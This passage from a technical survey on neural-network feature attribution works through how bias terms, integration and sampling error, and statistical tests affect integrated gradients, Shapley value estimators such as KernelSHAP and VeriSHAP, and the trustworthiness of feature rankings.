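where the second sum runs over all the biases $b_j$ in the network. The proof treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which turns the network into one without biases. In the small network the inner bias contributes $-1 \times 3 = -3$ and the output bias 0.5, so the full account is $6 + 4 - 3 + 0.5 = 7.5$. As Sarpong and Commey point out, these numbers sum to $f(x)$ itself and not to $f(x) - f(0)$, so one cannot compare the total directly with that of integrated gradients.

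Srinivas and Fleuret argue that the biases need separate attributions. A linear model with $d$ features has $d$ weights and a constant, and $d$ attributions cannot record them all. They prove that, in general, no list of one number per feature can both account for the output and depend only on the linear piece on which the input lies. A decomposition with separate bias terms can do both, but it may still not show how a feature affects the output. For $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the example in which gradient times input gives $x$ no credit, the decomposition assigns the whole output to the outer bias and nothing to $x$.

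A network may have thousands of biases, so Srinivas and Fleuret also combine their contributions into a single image, called FullGrad. In a convolutional network each bias acts at every position of a layer, so its contributions can be drawn as a map. FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales each map, enlarges it to the size of the input and adds the maps together. This loses the signs and the exact total, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that FullGrad also leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers. In tests that removed the least important pixels first, the output changed less with FullGrad than with the methods Srinivas and Fleuret compared it with, including integrated gradients. However, Grabska-Barwińska got better maps by replacing the bias terms with gradient times activation at the hidden layers. This suggests that FullGrad's good results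 come more from including information from the deeper layers than from accounting for the biases.

The remaining option is to divide the leftover among the features, and the result depends on the rule used. Adding an equal share to every feature's attribution, or multiplying all the attributions by the same positive number, never changes the features' order, but a rule that works backward layer by layer can. Layer-wise relevance propagation is such a rule when its denominators omit the biases. In the small network, the hidden unit contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes 4 to the output, so the rule divides 7.5 between them in the ratio 3 to 4, then passes the hidden unit's share to $x_1$, its only input. With the biases in the denominators, as in the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the rule reduces to gradient times input on a ReLU network.

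| Treatment of the output of 7.5 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Separate line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 4 | −2.5 |
| Leftover divided equally | 4.75 | 2.75 | none |
| Leftover divided in proportion | 4.5 | 3 | none |
| Leftover divided layer by layer | 3.21 | 4.29 | none |

The layer-by-layer rule agrees with integrated gradients from zero because it assigns the inner bias to $x_1$, the only feature that reaches that unit. In a real network most units mix many features, and nothing in the model determines which of them a bias belongs to. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes propose three rules for dividing it in their method, bias backpropagation. One assigns a negative bias mainly to the inputs with the largest positive contributions, on the reasoning that the bias serves to offset them.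 Under each rule, the shares sum exactly to $b(x)$. Dividing the leftover is reasonable if users need a single number per feature, as long as the report includes the rule and the size of the leftover.

### Relaxing completeness

Some researchers doubt that the total matters this much. Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases from a ResNet-50 and retrained it until it recovered more than 99% of its performance. For a photograph of a gazelle, the attributions at each layer of the original network had sums far from the output of 18.3, and many were negative. In the new network, every layer's attributions summed to its output of 20.2. The signed maps became more accurate, but maps of unsigned importance hardly improved. She concluded that interpretability does not require completeness.

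Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, object that rescaling can produce a correct total even for a map that gives every pixel the same value. They instead ask for the attributions in each part of an image to sum roughly to the model's response when only that part is visible. If a classifier gives the same score for an owl under several masks, the attribution must lie in the region they all leave visible.

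The method of Haddad and colleagues covers random patches of the image with black and records the model's response to each masked copy. It then adjusts the attributions to reduce the squared completeness gaps over all the masks, with additional terms that favour smooth maps. It needs only the model's outputs and is closely related to LIME. It also depends on a reference, because the patches are black, though Haddad and colleagues report similar trends with other references.

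The product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ shows what this approach loses. The response is 6 with both features visible and 0 with either one alone, and no two attributions can match all three responses. The complete attribution of 3 and 3 matches the total but is wrong by 3 for each feature alone. Minimising the method's loss over the three cases, without the smoothing terms, gives 1.5 and 1.5, which is wrong by 1.5 for each feature alone and by 3 for the total. That is a fair compromise for finding the important region of a picture, but not for a bank that has to account for every point of an applicant's score.

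## Controlling integration and sampling error

For a given reference input and value function, integrated gradients and Shapley values have exact answers. Software usually approximates them by averaging gradients at a few points on the line between the reference and the input, or by averaging over a sample of the possible feature orders. More computation shrinks both kinds of error, but it is harder to know when to stop, because the completeness gap is only a rough check on integrated gradients and can't reveal error in the most popular Shapley estimator.

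### Integrating along the line

A Riemann sum divides the line from the reference input to the actual input into $m$ equal steps and takes the gradient at one point in each. The formula that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend uses the end of each step:

$$\phi_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Bigr)$$

For the small network at $(2, 2)$ with the reference $(0, 0)$, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 2 everywhere, so any number of steps gives $x_2$ its correct attribution of 4. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ jumps from 0 to 3 halfway along the line, so its estimated average depends on how many of the points lie beyond the jump.

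| Steps | $x_1$ (true value 3) | $x_2$ (true value 4) | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.6 |

One step uses only the gradient at the input, so it equals gradient times input and ranks the features in the wrong order. Three steps produce a tie, and five produce the right order. The error is $3/m$ for any odd number of steps $m$. Even numbers happen to give exactly 3, because one step then ends at the jump.

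The completeness gap measures the integration error in the sum of the attributions, as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* proves for Riemann sums. The percentage error for a single feature can be larger. Nine steps bring the gap in the small network below 5% of the 7 points, but the attribution of $x_1$ is still 11% too high. Errors can also cancel across features. For the function $3\max(0, x_1 - 1) - 3\max(0, x_2 - 1)$ at the same input, one step gives attributions of 6 and $-6$, so the gap is zero even though both are twice their true size.

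The trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. If the gradient changes smoothly, doubling the number of steps cuts the error to about a quarter, while the Riemann sum's error falls to about half. Gradients in ReLU networks jump, which removes this advantage. In the small network, the trapezoidal rule gives $x_1$ an attribution of exactly 3 with three steps but 2.25 with four, if the software sets the derivative of ReLU to 0 at the kink, as it usually does.

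Gauss–Legendre integration, which APEX uses to integrate polynomials exactly, spaces its points unevenly and gives them different weights. It works well on other smooth functions too, but has no guarantee for a ReLU network. In the small network, the attribution to $x_1$ is exactly 3 with two points and 1.67 with three.

### Exact integration for ReLU networks

A ReLU network's gradient is constant between jumps, so one can compute integrated gradients exactly by finding all the jumps on the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, cut the line wherever a unit in the first layer switches on or off, then repeat this for each later layer within the resulting pieces. Adding up each piece's gradient times its width gives the exact attributions, as in the hand calculation for the small network, which had two pieces. The method also covers convolution,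 max pooling and batch normalization without changing the model, but not softmax attention, which is not piecewise linear.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used exact attributions to measure how well the usual completeness check works. For three classifiers of small photographs, they raised the number of points until the attributions roughly summed to the right total, then compared them with the exact ones. They also counted how many points were needed to get reliably within 5% of the exact attributions.

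| Network | Mean error when the total looks right | Points for 5% error, Riemann sum | Points for 5% error, trapezoidal rule | Gradients for the exact result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 139 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24% | 148 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45% | 278 | 223 | 14,065 |

An attribution can pass the completeness check and still be badly wrong, at least with a loose tolerance, because each total here sums thousands of attributions whose errors can cancel. The trapezoidal rule needed fewer points on average than the Riemann sum, but it was less accurate on some images. The averages for 5% error exclude images that needed more than 1,000 points, so the hardest images need more points than the table shows.

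Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that some numbers of points gave a low error by chance. Five points might work very well, for example, when four or six would do badly. They therefore required the error to stay below 5% for up to five further points. Someone without the exact values can run a similar check by comparing the attributions from several numbers of points.

### How many points a model needs

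Some models need more than the usual 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model they describe as highly nonlinear. For larger language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings from 100 to 1,500 points. The completeness gap levelled off at around 500 points for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. It fell more slowly and less evenly for Qwen, so the main experiments used 1,000 points for that model.

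Normalization layers can make the integral much harder to approximate. In the earlier RMSNorm example with a zero reference, the logit rises almost all the way to 9 before the first point of an evenly spaced sum. With a constant of $10^{-5}$ under the square root, the exact attributions are 14.85 and $-5.85$, but a Riemann sum with 100 steps gives 9.4 and $-9.4$, which add up to 0.04 instead of 9. With 1,000 steps the total is still only 2.8. The trapezoidal rule with 100 steps gives a total of 71 because it includes the enormous gradient at zero. In all three cases, the completeness gap is large enough to expose the error.

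A better remedy than adding points everywhere is to put them where the gradient changes quickly. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) chooses the points that minimise an approximate bound on the error. If $g(\alpha)$ is the derivative at position $\alpha$ on the line, the bound for a sum that uses the start of each step is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |g'(\alpha_i)| \, (\alpha_{i+1} - \alpha_i)^2.$$

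Steps should therefore be short where $g'$ is large. The bound comes from a Taylor expansion, which is not valid at a jump. In the small network $g'$ is zero on both sides of the jump, so the formula predicts no error.

Some reference inputs also need more points than others. *XU-RS* (2026) averages over 128 references, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This takes 73,216 gradients, 28% of what 2,048 points for every reference would take, although earlier trial calculations required additional computation. Curved paths add another error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) has to estimate both the direction of its path and the integral numerically, and both errors shrink as the steps get shorter.

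### Sampling orders

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) chooses the points on the line at random in one of its estimators. In the small network, each random point gives $x_1$ an attribution of either 0 or 6. The expected value is correct, but a single draw is off by 3, and the typical error of an average over $m$ draws is $3/\sqrt{m}$. The typical error is therefore 0.3 with 100 random points, compared with an error of 0.03 with 101 even steps.

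Random sampling is the standard way to estimate Shapley values, because there are far too many feature orders to enumerate and they do not lie along a line. Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of the orders. In the earlier example of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, $x_1$ gets 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, so an estimate from either order alone is off by 45 from the Shapley value of 170.

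Independent errors partly cancel when averaged, so with $M$ orders the typical error is $45/\sqrt{M}$. That is 4.5 for 100 orders, and reducing it to 0.45 takes 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. The typical error with a single order depends on how strongly the features interact. If they do not interact, as in the small network, a single order gives the exact answer.

In permutation sampling, the attributions from any single order sum to the right total, so the completeness gap is always zero and can't be used to estimate the error. Instead, the error of a feature's average can be estimated by dividing the standard deviation of its values across the $M$ sampled orders by $\sqrt{M}$.

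Each order takes $d + 1$ runs of the model for $d$ features, which is very slow for images. Schut and colleagues treated every colour value of every pixel as a feature and timed a single order at 696 seconds for a ResNet-50 and 6,064 seconds for a vision transformer. A hundred orders would take about 19 hours on the ResNet-50.

Their faster method, MMBS, adds the features in a few large groups instead of one at a time and uses a gradient at a random point to divide each group's effect among its members. With eight groups, one order takes 0.23 seconds on the ResNet-50, so the 1,024 orders they used take about four minutes. On small pictures of clothing, the results were very close to those of a long permutation sampling run. The evidence on ImageNet is weaker because a reference run would have taken too long. MMBS attributions sum to the right total only on average, so the completeness gap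 shows at least part of the error.

### KernelSHAP and its constraint

KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, turns the problem into a regression. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values are the numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S} w(|S|) \Bigl( \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i - \bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset)\bigr) \Bigr)^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{s} \, s \, (d - s)},$$

subject to the constraint that they sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The outer sum runs over all subsets except the empty set and the full set. In other words, the Shapley values are the best additive approximation to the value function, with a particular weight for each size of subset. KernelSHAP evaluates the model on a random sample of subsets and solves the same regression on the sample.

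The constraint holds for a sample of any size. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ there are only two subsets to sample, one for each feature alone, with outputs of 125 and 1. If KernelSHAP draws both, the regression gives the correct values of 170 and 46. If it draws only the first, $x_1$ gets 125 and the constraint assigns the remaining 91 of the total 216 to $x_2$, the same wrong values that a single order gives. A completeness gap of zero for KernelSHAP therefore confirms only that the software solved the regression.

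The error of KernelSHAP also shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of model evaluations, but running the procedure once gives no direct estimate of that error. The simplest remedy is to repeat the whole procedure with different random samples and look at the spread of the results. This shows the sampling noise, but not any bias that all the repetitions share.

### Better estimators

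Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, improved KernelSHAP by changing how it samples subsets of features. KernelSHAP favours very small and very large subsets. With 100 features, it draws subsets of one feature about 25 times as often as subsets of 50. Their method, LeverageSHAP, picks a subset size, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random subset of that size. They proved that this samples each subset in proportion to its leverage score, a standard measure of how much a data point matters to a regression.

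With LeverageSHAP, for any fixed chance of failure, on the order of $d \log d + d/\epsilon$ model runs are enough to bring the squared error of the regression over all subsets within a factor of $1 + \epsilon$ of the minimum. The excess squared error therefore falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs, and the error itself in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The minimum is zero if the features do not interact, so the guarantee is strongest for nearly additive models. However, it leaves out constants, and a user cannot calculate from it how wrong a particular attribution is. In Musco and Witter's experiments, LeverageSHAP had about 50% less error on average than the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library.

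Another way to reduce the noise is to fit a simpler model to the sampled outputs, choosing one whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. TreeMSR and LinearMSR, which Witter, Liu and Musco introduced in 2025, do this with decision trees and a linear model, respectively. Sampling is then needed only to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the original model and the simpler one. Because Shapley values are linear, the two parts can be added. If the simpler model fits well, the difference is small, and so is the noise.

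### Guaranteed bounds with VeriSHAP

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSHAP, an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the Shapley values of an unmodified neural network. The bounds tighten as the algorithm runs and eventually meet at the exact values. VeriSHAP adapts tools from neural network verification, which proves statements about a network's output for a range of inputs at once.

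The procedure is called branch and bound. To bound the Shapley value of one feature, it works as follows:

1. Put all the subsets of the other features into a single group, or branch.
2. Find a lower and an upper bound on the feature's contribution that hold for every subset in the branch. VeriSHAP does this by letting each undecided feature vary anywhere between absent (0) and present (1) and passing the resulting range through the network layer by layer.
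3. Multiply the bounds for each branch by the total Shapley weight of its subsets, which a simple formula gives, and add up the results.
4. Split the branches that contribute most to the uncertainty. Each split decides one more feature, with one new branch for the subsets that include it and one for those that do not. Then return to step 2.

In $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, if $x_2$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the output is between 125 and 216 with $x_1$ present and between 0 and 1 without it. The contribution of $x_1$ is therefore between 124 and 216, and so is its Shapley value. Splitting on $x_2$ gives two branches, each with a weight of one half, where $x_1$ contributes 125 and 215, so both bounds become 170.

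In the worst case, the algorithm has to split until every branch holds a single subset, which is no better than trying all of them. It saves time when the bounds for a large branch coincide, because it doesn't have to split that branch further. The bounds coincide immediately for a linear model and can coincide early for a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear.

No algorithm is likely to compute exact Shapley values quickly for every network, because the problem is #P-hard. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. A polynomial-time algorithm for exact Shapley values would therefore also make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

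Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with an optimised program that tries every subset. They explained ten predictions per dataset on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor, with a limit of ten minutes each. The value function averaged the output over 100 background examples. "Within 10%" means that the midpoint of the bounds is off by at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Trying every subset | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
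|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (credit) | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | out of memory | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default (credit cards) | 23 | out of memory | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| BreastCancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | out of memory | 269 s | not reached | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached | not reached |

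The number of features predicts running time poorly. Three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, never reached even the 10% bounds. The width of the first bounds predicts running time much better, so a user can tell early if a model is unlikely to reach useful bounds. Bounds of 10% are also fairly loose. They may not show whether a feature that accounts for 5% of the output raised or lowered the score.

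The largest exact result is for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Dividing the image into an 8 × 8 grid gives $2^{64}$ subsets of blocks, and VeriSHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds because the output stayed constant across many subsets. This was probably an unusually easy case, since the reference was an all-zero image and much of a digit image is already empty background.

Most of the networks for tabular data had two hidden layers of at most 64 units, and none of the experiments used a transformer. On Mushroom, running time grew only in proportion to network size, but smooth activation functions increased it. A small network took 25 seconds with ReLU and 670 seconds with tanh. Even so, a bank with a 20-feature credit model can use VeriSHAP to compute exact Shapley values in 20 seconds per decision, without retraining the model.

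### Testing the estimators against exact values

Researchers had tested Shapley estimators mostly on tiny networks or on decision trees, where exact values are easy to compute. Boetius and colleagues used VeriSHAP's results to test them on networks with more features. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests, and LinearMSR was about as accurate as LeverageSHAP. TreeMSR's accuracy varied a lot across datasets, which tests on tree models had not revealed. A tree-based approximation has an advantage when the model it approximates is also made of trees.

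None of the estimators matched VeriSHAP's accuracy before running out of memory. A single run was much faster than VeriSHAP but gave no indication of its own error. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times at its largest sample size took 346 seconds on Mushroom, 123 on Default and 351 on Auto, compared with 25, 133 and 316 for exact values from VeriSHAP. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because ten repetitions would give a usable estimate of the spread in a tenth of the time, so sampling is still faster for a rough answer.

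### When to stop

The tolerance in these rules is the largest error in a single attribution that the user can accept.

| Method | What to check | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | The completeness gap, and how much each attribution changes when the number of points doubles | Both stay below the tolerance for several numbers of points |
| Exact integration of a ReLU network | Nothing | After adding up all the pieces |
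| Permutation sampling | Each feature's spread across orders, divided by $\sqrt{M}$ | Twice this value is below the tolerance |
| KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP, TreeMSR and LinearMSR | Each feature's spread across at least ten independent runs | Twice the spread is below the tolerance |
| VeriSHAP | Half the distance between the bounds | It is below the tolerance, or the first bounds are too wide to continue |

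Some errors remain however much computation one spends:

- **An unsuitable reference input.** Schut and colleagues explained a photograph of a toucan with five references: black, white, the average colour, noise and a blurred copy. The network gave each of them a probability below 0.5% of being a toucan, yet the attributions looked different every time.
- **An unsuitable value function.** VeriSHAP's bounds are guaranteed only for the value function it receives.
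- **Frozen nonlinearities and Taylor remainders.** Relevance propagation, DecompX and gradient times input have no number of samples to increase.
- **Interactions between features.** One number per feature cannot record them, even if every number is exact.
- **Rounding.** More points do not help once the gap is down to rounding error, and only higher numerical precision reduces it further.

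## Judging whether the order of features can be trusted

Most people who read an attribution look at which features come first and pay little attention to the numbers. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) gives the example of a scientist whose model predicts disease risk from a genetic profile, and who then studies the highest-scoring genes. An error in the scores matters here only if it changes which genes come first, which depends on how large the errors can be relative to the gaps between scores.

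### The margin rule

The margin between two features is the difference between their attributions. Suppose every computed attribution $\hat\phi_i$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of its true value $\phi_i$, where "true" means the exact value of a stated quantity, such as the Shapley value for a given value function. In the worst case, the leading feature's attribution is too low by $\varepsilon$ and the other's is too high by $\varepsilon$, so

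$$\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j \ge (\phi_i - \varepsilon) - (\phi_j + \varepsilon) = (\phi_i - \phi_j) - 2\varepsilon.$$

If each computed attribution is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, two features keep their order whenever their true values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. Users see only the computed values, but if those differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, the true values have the same order.

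Attributions of 4, 3 and 1 have margins of 1 and 2 between neighbours. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, both margins exceed $2\varepsilon = 0.8$, so the whole order can be trusted. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, the first two features could be in the wrong order, because their margin of 1 is below $2\varepsilon = 1.2$, but the third is certainly last. An explanation could then name the top two features without ranking them.

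The rule also applies to rankings by magnitude. Taking absolute values never increases an error, so $\varepsilon$ stays the same and the margin becomes the difference between the magnitudes.

Two features separated by a margin below $2\varepsilon$ may still be in the right order. If a method overstates both by the same amount, their order stays the same no matter how large the error is. Whether the order is right depends on the error in the difference between the two attributions, and $2\varepsilon$ is only an upper limit on that error.

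The hard part is finding $\varepsilon$. For Shapley values, Boetius and colleagues' VeriSHAP computes guaranteed bounds that provide it, and the order of two features is certain once their bounds no longer overlap. For example, if every midpoint is within 1% of the model's output from the true Shapley value, the order is certain for every pair whose midpoints differ by more than 2% of the output. For integrated gradients, doubling the number of points gives a rough estimate of the integration error. Relevance propagation, DecompX and gradient times input provide no estimate of $\varepsilon$.

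### A correct total does not protect the order

The completeness gap is easy to compute, but it can't be used as $\varepsilon$ because errors in different features can cancel. If the true attributions are $(4, 3, 1)$ and a method returns $(3, 4, 1)$, both sum to 8, so the gap is zero even though the wrong feature ranks first. The attributions $(104, -97, 1)$ also sum to 8, with errors of 100 in each of the first two features.

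The gap sets a lower limit on the largest error. The errors of $d$ features add up to the gap, so at least one attribution must be off by at least the size of the gap divided by $d$. The margin rule needs an upper limit, which the gap cannot provide. A large gap also doesn't imply a wrong order. Attributions of $(8, 6, 2)$ overshoot the total by 8 and still rank the features correctly. This fits Nguyen's finding that the size of the gap correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did.

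Correcting the total can damage a ranking. Suppose a method returns $(3, -2)$, which sums to 1, when the correct total is $-1$. Spreading the gap equally subtracts 1 from each feature and gives $(2, -3)$. The first feature still has the higher signed value, but the second now has the larger magnitude, so software that sorts by magnitude puts it first. This reversal happens whenever the correction subtracts more than 0.5 from each feature, which is half the margin between the original magnitudes. Rescaling to the correct total instead multiplies both values by $-1$, which gives $(-3, 2)$ and reverses the signed order.

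Freezing part of a model can also reverse the order of features without changing their total. In the earlier RMSNorm example, with $h = (1, 7)$, $w = (10, 5)$ and a logit of 9, freezing the scale attributes 2 to the first coordinate and 7 to the second. The exact Shapley values are 8.04 and 0.96, which follow from the logits with coordinates set to zero (14.14 with only the first coordinate present and 7.07 with only the second). Both pairs sum to 9, but they rank the coordinates in opposite orders. The exact values differ by 7.1, but the frozen attributions are off by 6.0 each, so the difference would have to exceed 12.1 to guarantee the correct order.

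The same limitation applies to recent guarantees for concept attributions, which divide an output among patterns inside the network, such as textures or parts of objects. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, consider methods that approximate a layer's activity with a limited number of concepts. They bound the error in the total by the sum of two parts:

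- The fidelity error is the change in the model's output when the approximation replaces the layer's real activity. It is at most the size of the approximation error times the largest factor by which the rest of the network can amplify a change.
- The additivity error is the difference between the sum of the concepts' contributions and the output computed from the approximation. It is zero if the output depends linearly on the concepts, and otherwise has a limit that grows with the curvature.

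Kůr and colleagues tested these bounds on a ResNet-50 image classifier. The actual fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. When they used a nonlinear method to rebuild the layer's activity, the bound on the total was 100 to 1,000 times too high. Even a tight bound would not establish the order of the concepts, because it limits only the error in their sum, averaged over many inputs. A user would need a separate bound for each concept's share.

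### How often sampling reverses a pair

An estimate from random samples has no fixed $\varepsilon$, but one can calculate the probability that it reverses the order of two features. Suppose the Shapley values of two features differ by 0.5, and each feature's marginal contribution varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 4. With 100 independent samples per feature, each average has a standard error of $4/\sqrt{100} = 0.4$, and their difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.57$. The order is wrong when chance shifts the difference by more than 0.5, or 0.88 standard errors, in the wrong direction, which happens about 19% of the time.

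To bring that down to 5%, the margin has to equal 1.645 standard errors, which requires

$$n = 2 \times 4^2 \times \left( \frac{1.645}{0.5} \right)^2 \approx 346.4,$$

or 347 samples for each feature. Halving the margin quadruples this to 1,386. A ranking of 20 features has 19 neighbouring pairs, and many of them may be close. If ten pairs each had an independent 5% chance of reversal, the chance of at least one error would be 40%.

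These figures assume independent samples, but many estimators use the same model runs for several features. What matters then is the variance of the difference between two features' samples:

$$\sigma_{ij}^2 = \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}$$

If the two samples tend to be high or low together, their covariance is positive and part of the noise cancels in the comparison. In the example above, a correlation of 0.8 would cut the number of samples from 347 to 70. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) introduces a method based on this effect, Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS). It draws one random subset of the features and measures every feature's contribution to that same subset, which takes $d + 1$ model runs for $d$ features.

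The sampling scheme can matter a lot when comparing two features. For example, the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ has Shapley values of 170 and 46. In permutation sampling, the two contributions from a single order sum to 216, so if one is too high, the other is too low by the same amount. Their difference has a standard deviation of 90, compared with 64 if the two features use independent samples and 52 with CMCS. Permutation sampling therefore needs three times as many rounds as CMCS to estimate the difference equally precisely, although each feature's own contribution is equally noisy under all three schemes. With many features, the fixed total creates much less negative correlation between any two contributions.

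### Testing a ranking after the fact

The true margin is unknown in practice, so Goldwasser and Hooker developed a statistical test that uses the observed margin. It first checks whether the top-ranked feature's true score is higher than all the others. If so, it checks the second-ranked feature, and so on until one fails. The result is a number $K$ such that the first $K$ ranks are all correct with a probability of at least, say, 95%. A variant tests whether the right $K$ features are at the top, ignoring their order.

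The test has to account for the user having picked the top-ranked feature from the same noisy scores. When the runner-up is the hardest feature to rule out as the true leader, this means halving the accepted error rate. In the example above, an observed difference of 0.5 would therefore need 492 samples per feature to pass at the 5% level, compared with 347 for an ordinary one-sided test of two features chosen in advance.

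Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural networks on five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features. For 30 inputs from each dataset, they ran two Shapley estimators 50 times. One of the datasets, German Credit, describes loan applicants using 20 features. On more than a quarter of its inputs, they could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level. The median number of verified ranks was one, and it rose to two when they accepted an error rate of 20%. At best, they could verify the first six.

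A leading feature that the test does not verify may still be the correct one, since the test shows only that the samples so far do not settle the order. More samples can settle it, and Goldwasser and Hooker's second procedure, StableSHAP, draws them only for pairs whose order is still in doubt. For one person in a census dataset, marital status led so clearly that the initial 100 samples were enough. Repeating an ordinary test until it gives a significant result would not be valid, because every repetition is another chance for a false positive. StableSHAP avoids this by discarding a pair's earlier samples before testing it again.

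The tests' error rates stayed within the guaranteed limits in all 60 combinations of dataset, estimator, target error rate and type of test. Goldwasser and Hooker took the most common ranking across the 50 runs as the correct one, which is reasonable for estimators that are right on average. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, object that the method assumes normally distributed and independent scores, which real data rarely provide. The error rates also held for KernelSHAP, whose scores are not independent, and this answers part of the objection.

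The test assumes unbiased scores, which is a more serious limitation for approximate explanations. Relevance propagation returns the same ranking on every run, so any order it gives looks certain. Measures of stability have the same weakness. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) scores an explanation by how clearly neighbouring features in the ranking separate across repeated runs. On two of its four datasets, SHAP's attributions were practically identical from run to run and scored the maximum of 1. A deterministic method with no tied features would also score 1, even if its ranking were wrong.

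### Ranges of ranks

One can give each feature a range of ranks consistent with the evidence instead of testing a single ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, do this for global importance, the average size of a feature's attributions over many inputs. They compare every pair of features with a paired t-test and adjust for the number of tests. If the tests show that one of five features is more important than two others and less important than a third, but don't settle how it compares with the fourth, it ranks second or third.

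The ranges are simultaneous, meaning that they all contain the true ranks at once with the stated probability. A user can therefore pick out the most interesting features after seeing the ranges without invalidating the guarantee. For example, the set of all features whose range includes third place or better contains the true top three with at least the stated probability, though it may have more than three members.

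For a model of bicycle rentals, Neuhof and Benjamini computed global importance from samples of 50 observations. Across 1,000 such samples, one ranking appeared 69.4% of the time, and another, which ranked the month and working-day features differently, appeared 29.1% of the time. They computed every individual Shapley value exactly, so the instability came entirely from the choice of observations. The same method should also work for a single prediction if sampled feature orders replace the observations, but it would then measure only sampling error.

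### Identifying only the top features

Many explanations report just a few features, and it can take far fewer samples to find these than to estimate every value. Kolpaczki and colleagues derive a lower limit on the probability of finding the right top $k$. If the correct set is unique and each feature gets $M$ samples, the limit is

$$1 - \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} \; \sum_{j \notin \text{top } k} \Phi\left( -\sqrt{M} \, \frac{\phi_i - \phi_j}{\sigma_{ij}} \right),$$

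where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Each term is the probability of reversing one pair, so only pairs on opposite sides of the cut matter. For true values of $(4, 3, 1)$, a standard deviation of 4 and 100 independent samples per feature, the probability of naming the right leader is at least 96%, while the probability of naming the right top two is above 99.9%. Anyone free to choose $k$ should therefore cut the list at a wide margin.

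Several algorithms concentrate their samples near the cut between the top $k$ features and the rest. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) samples the features whose membership in the top $k$ is most doubtful and stops once the confidence intervals on the two sides of the cut barely overlap. With high probability, every feature it returns is then within a chosen tolerance of the true top $k$. Goldwasser and Hooker point out that this allows a wrong feature into the list if its value is close enough. That is acceptable for finding important features, but a lender who must state the four main reasons for a refusal may need the exact set.

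In experiments by Kolpaczki and colleagues, the algorithms that estimated attribution values most accurately were not always the best at finding the top features. Benchmarks that report average squared error can therefore lead users to choose the wrong estimator for that task. Boetius and colleagues had exact Shapley values to compare against, but they too scored the estimators by squared error and largest error, not by rank. The largest error can still be used directly, because it is the $\varepsilon$ in the margin rule.

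RAMPART, a method from Chen and colleagues, fits many new models to random subsets of the data and features, averages the resulting ranks, and repeatedly drops the lower-ranked half of the features. They prove that it finds the correct top ranks with high probability under certain assumptions. However, its ranking describes the many models it trains, so it cannot explain a decision made by one existing model.

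### Exact rankings that disagree

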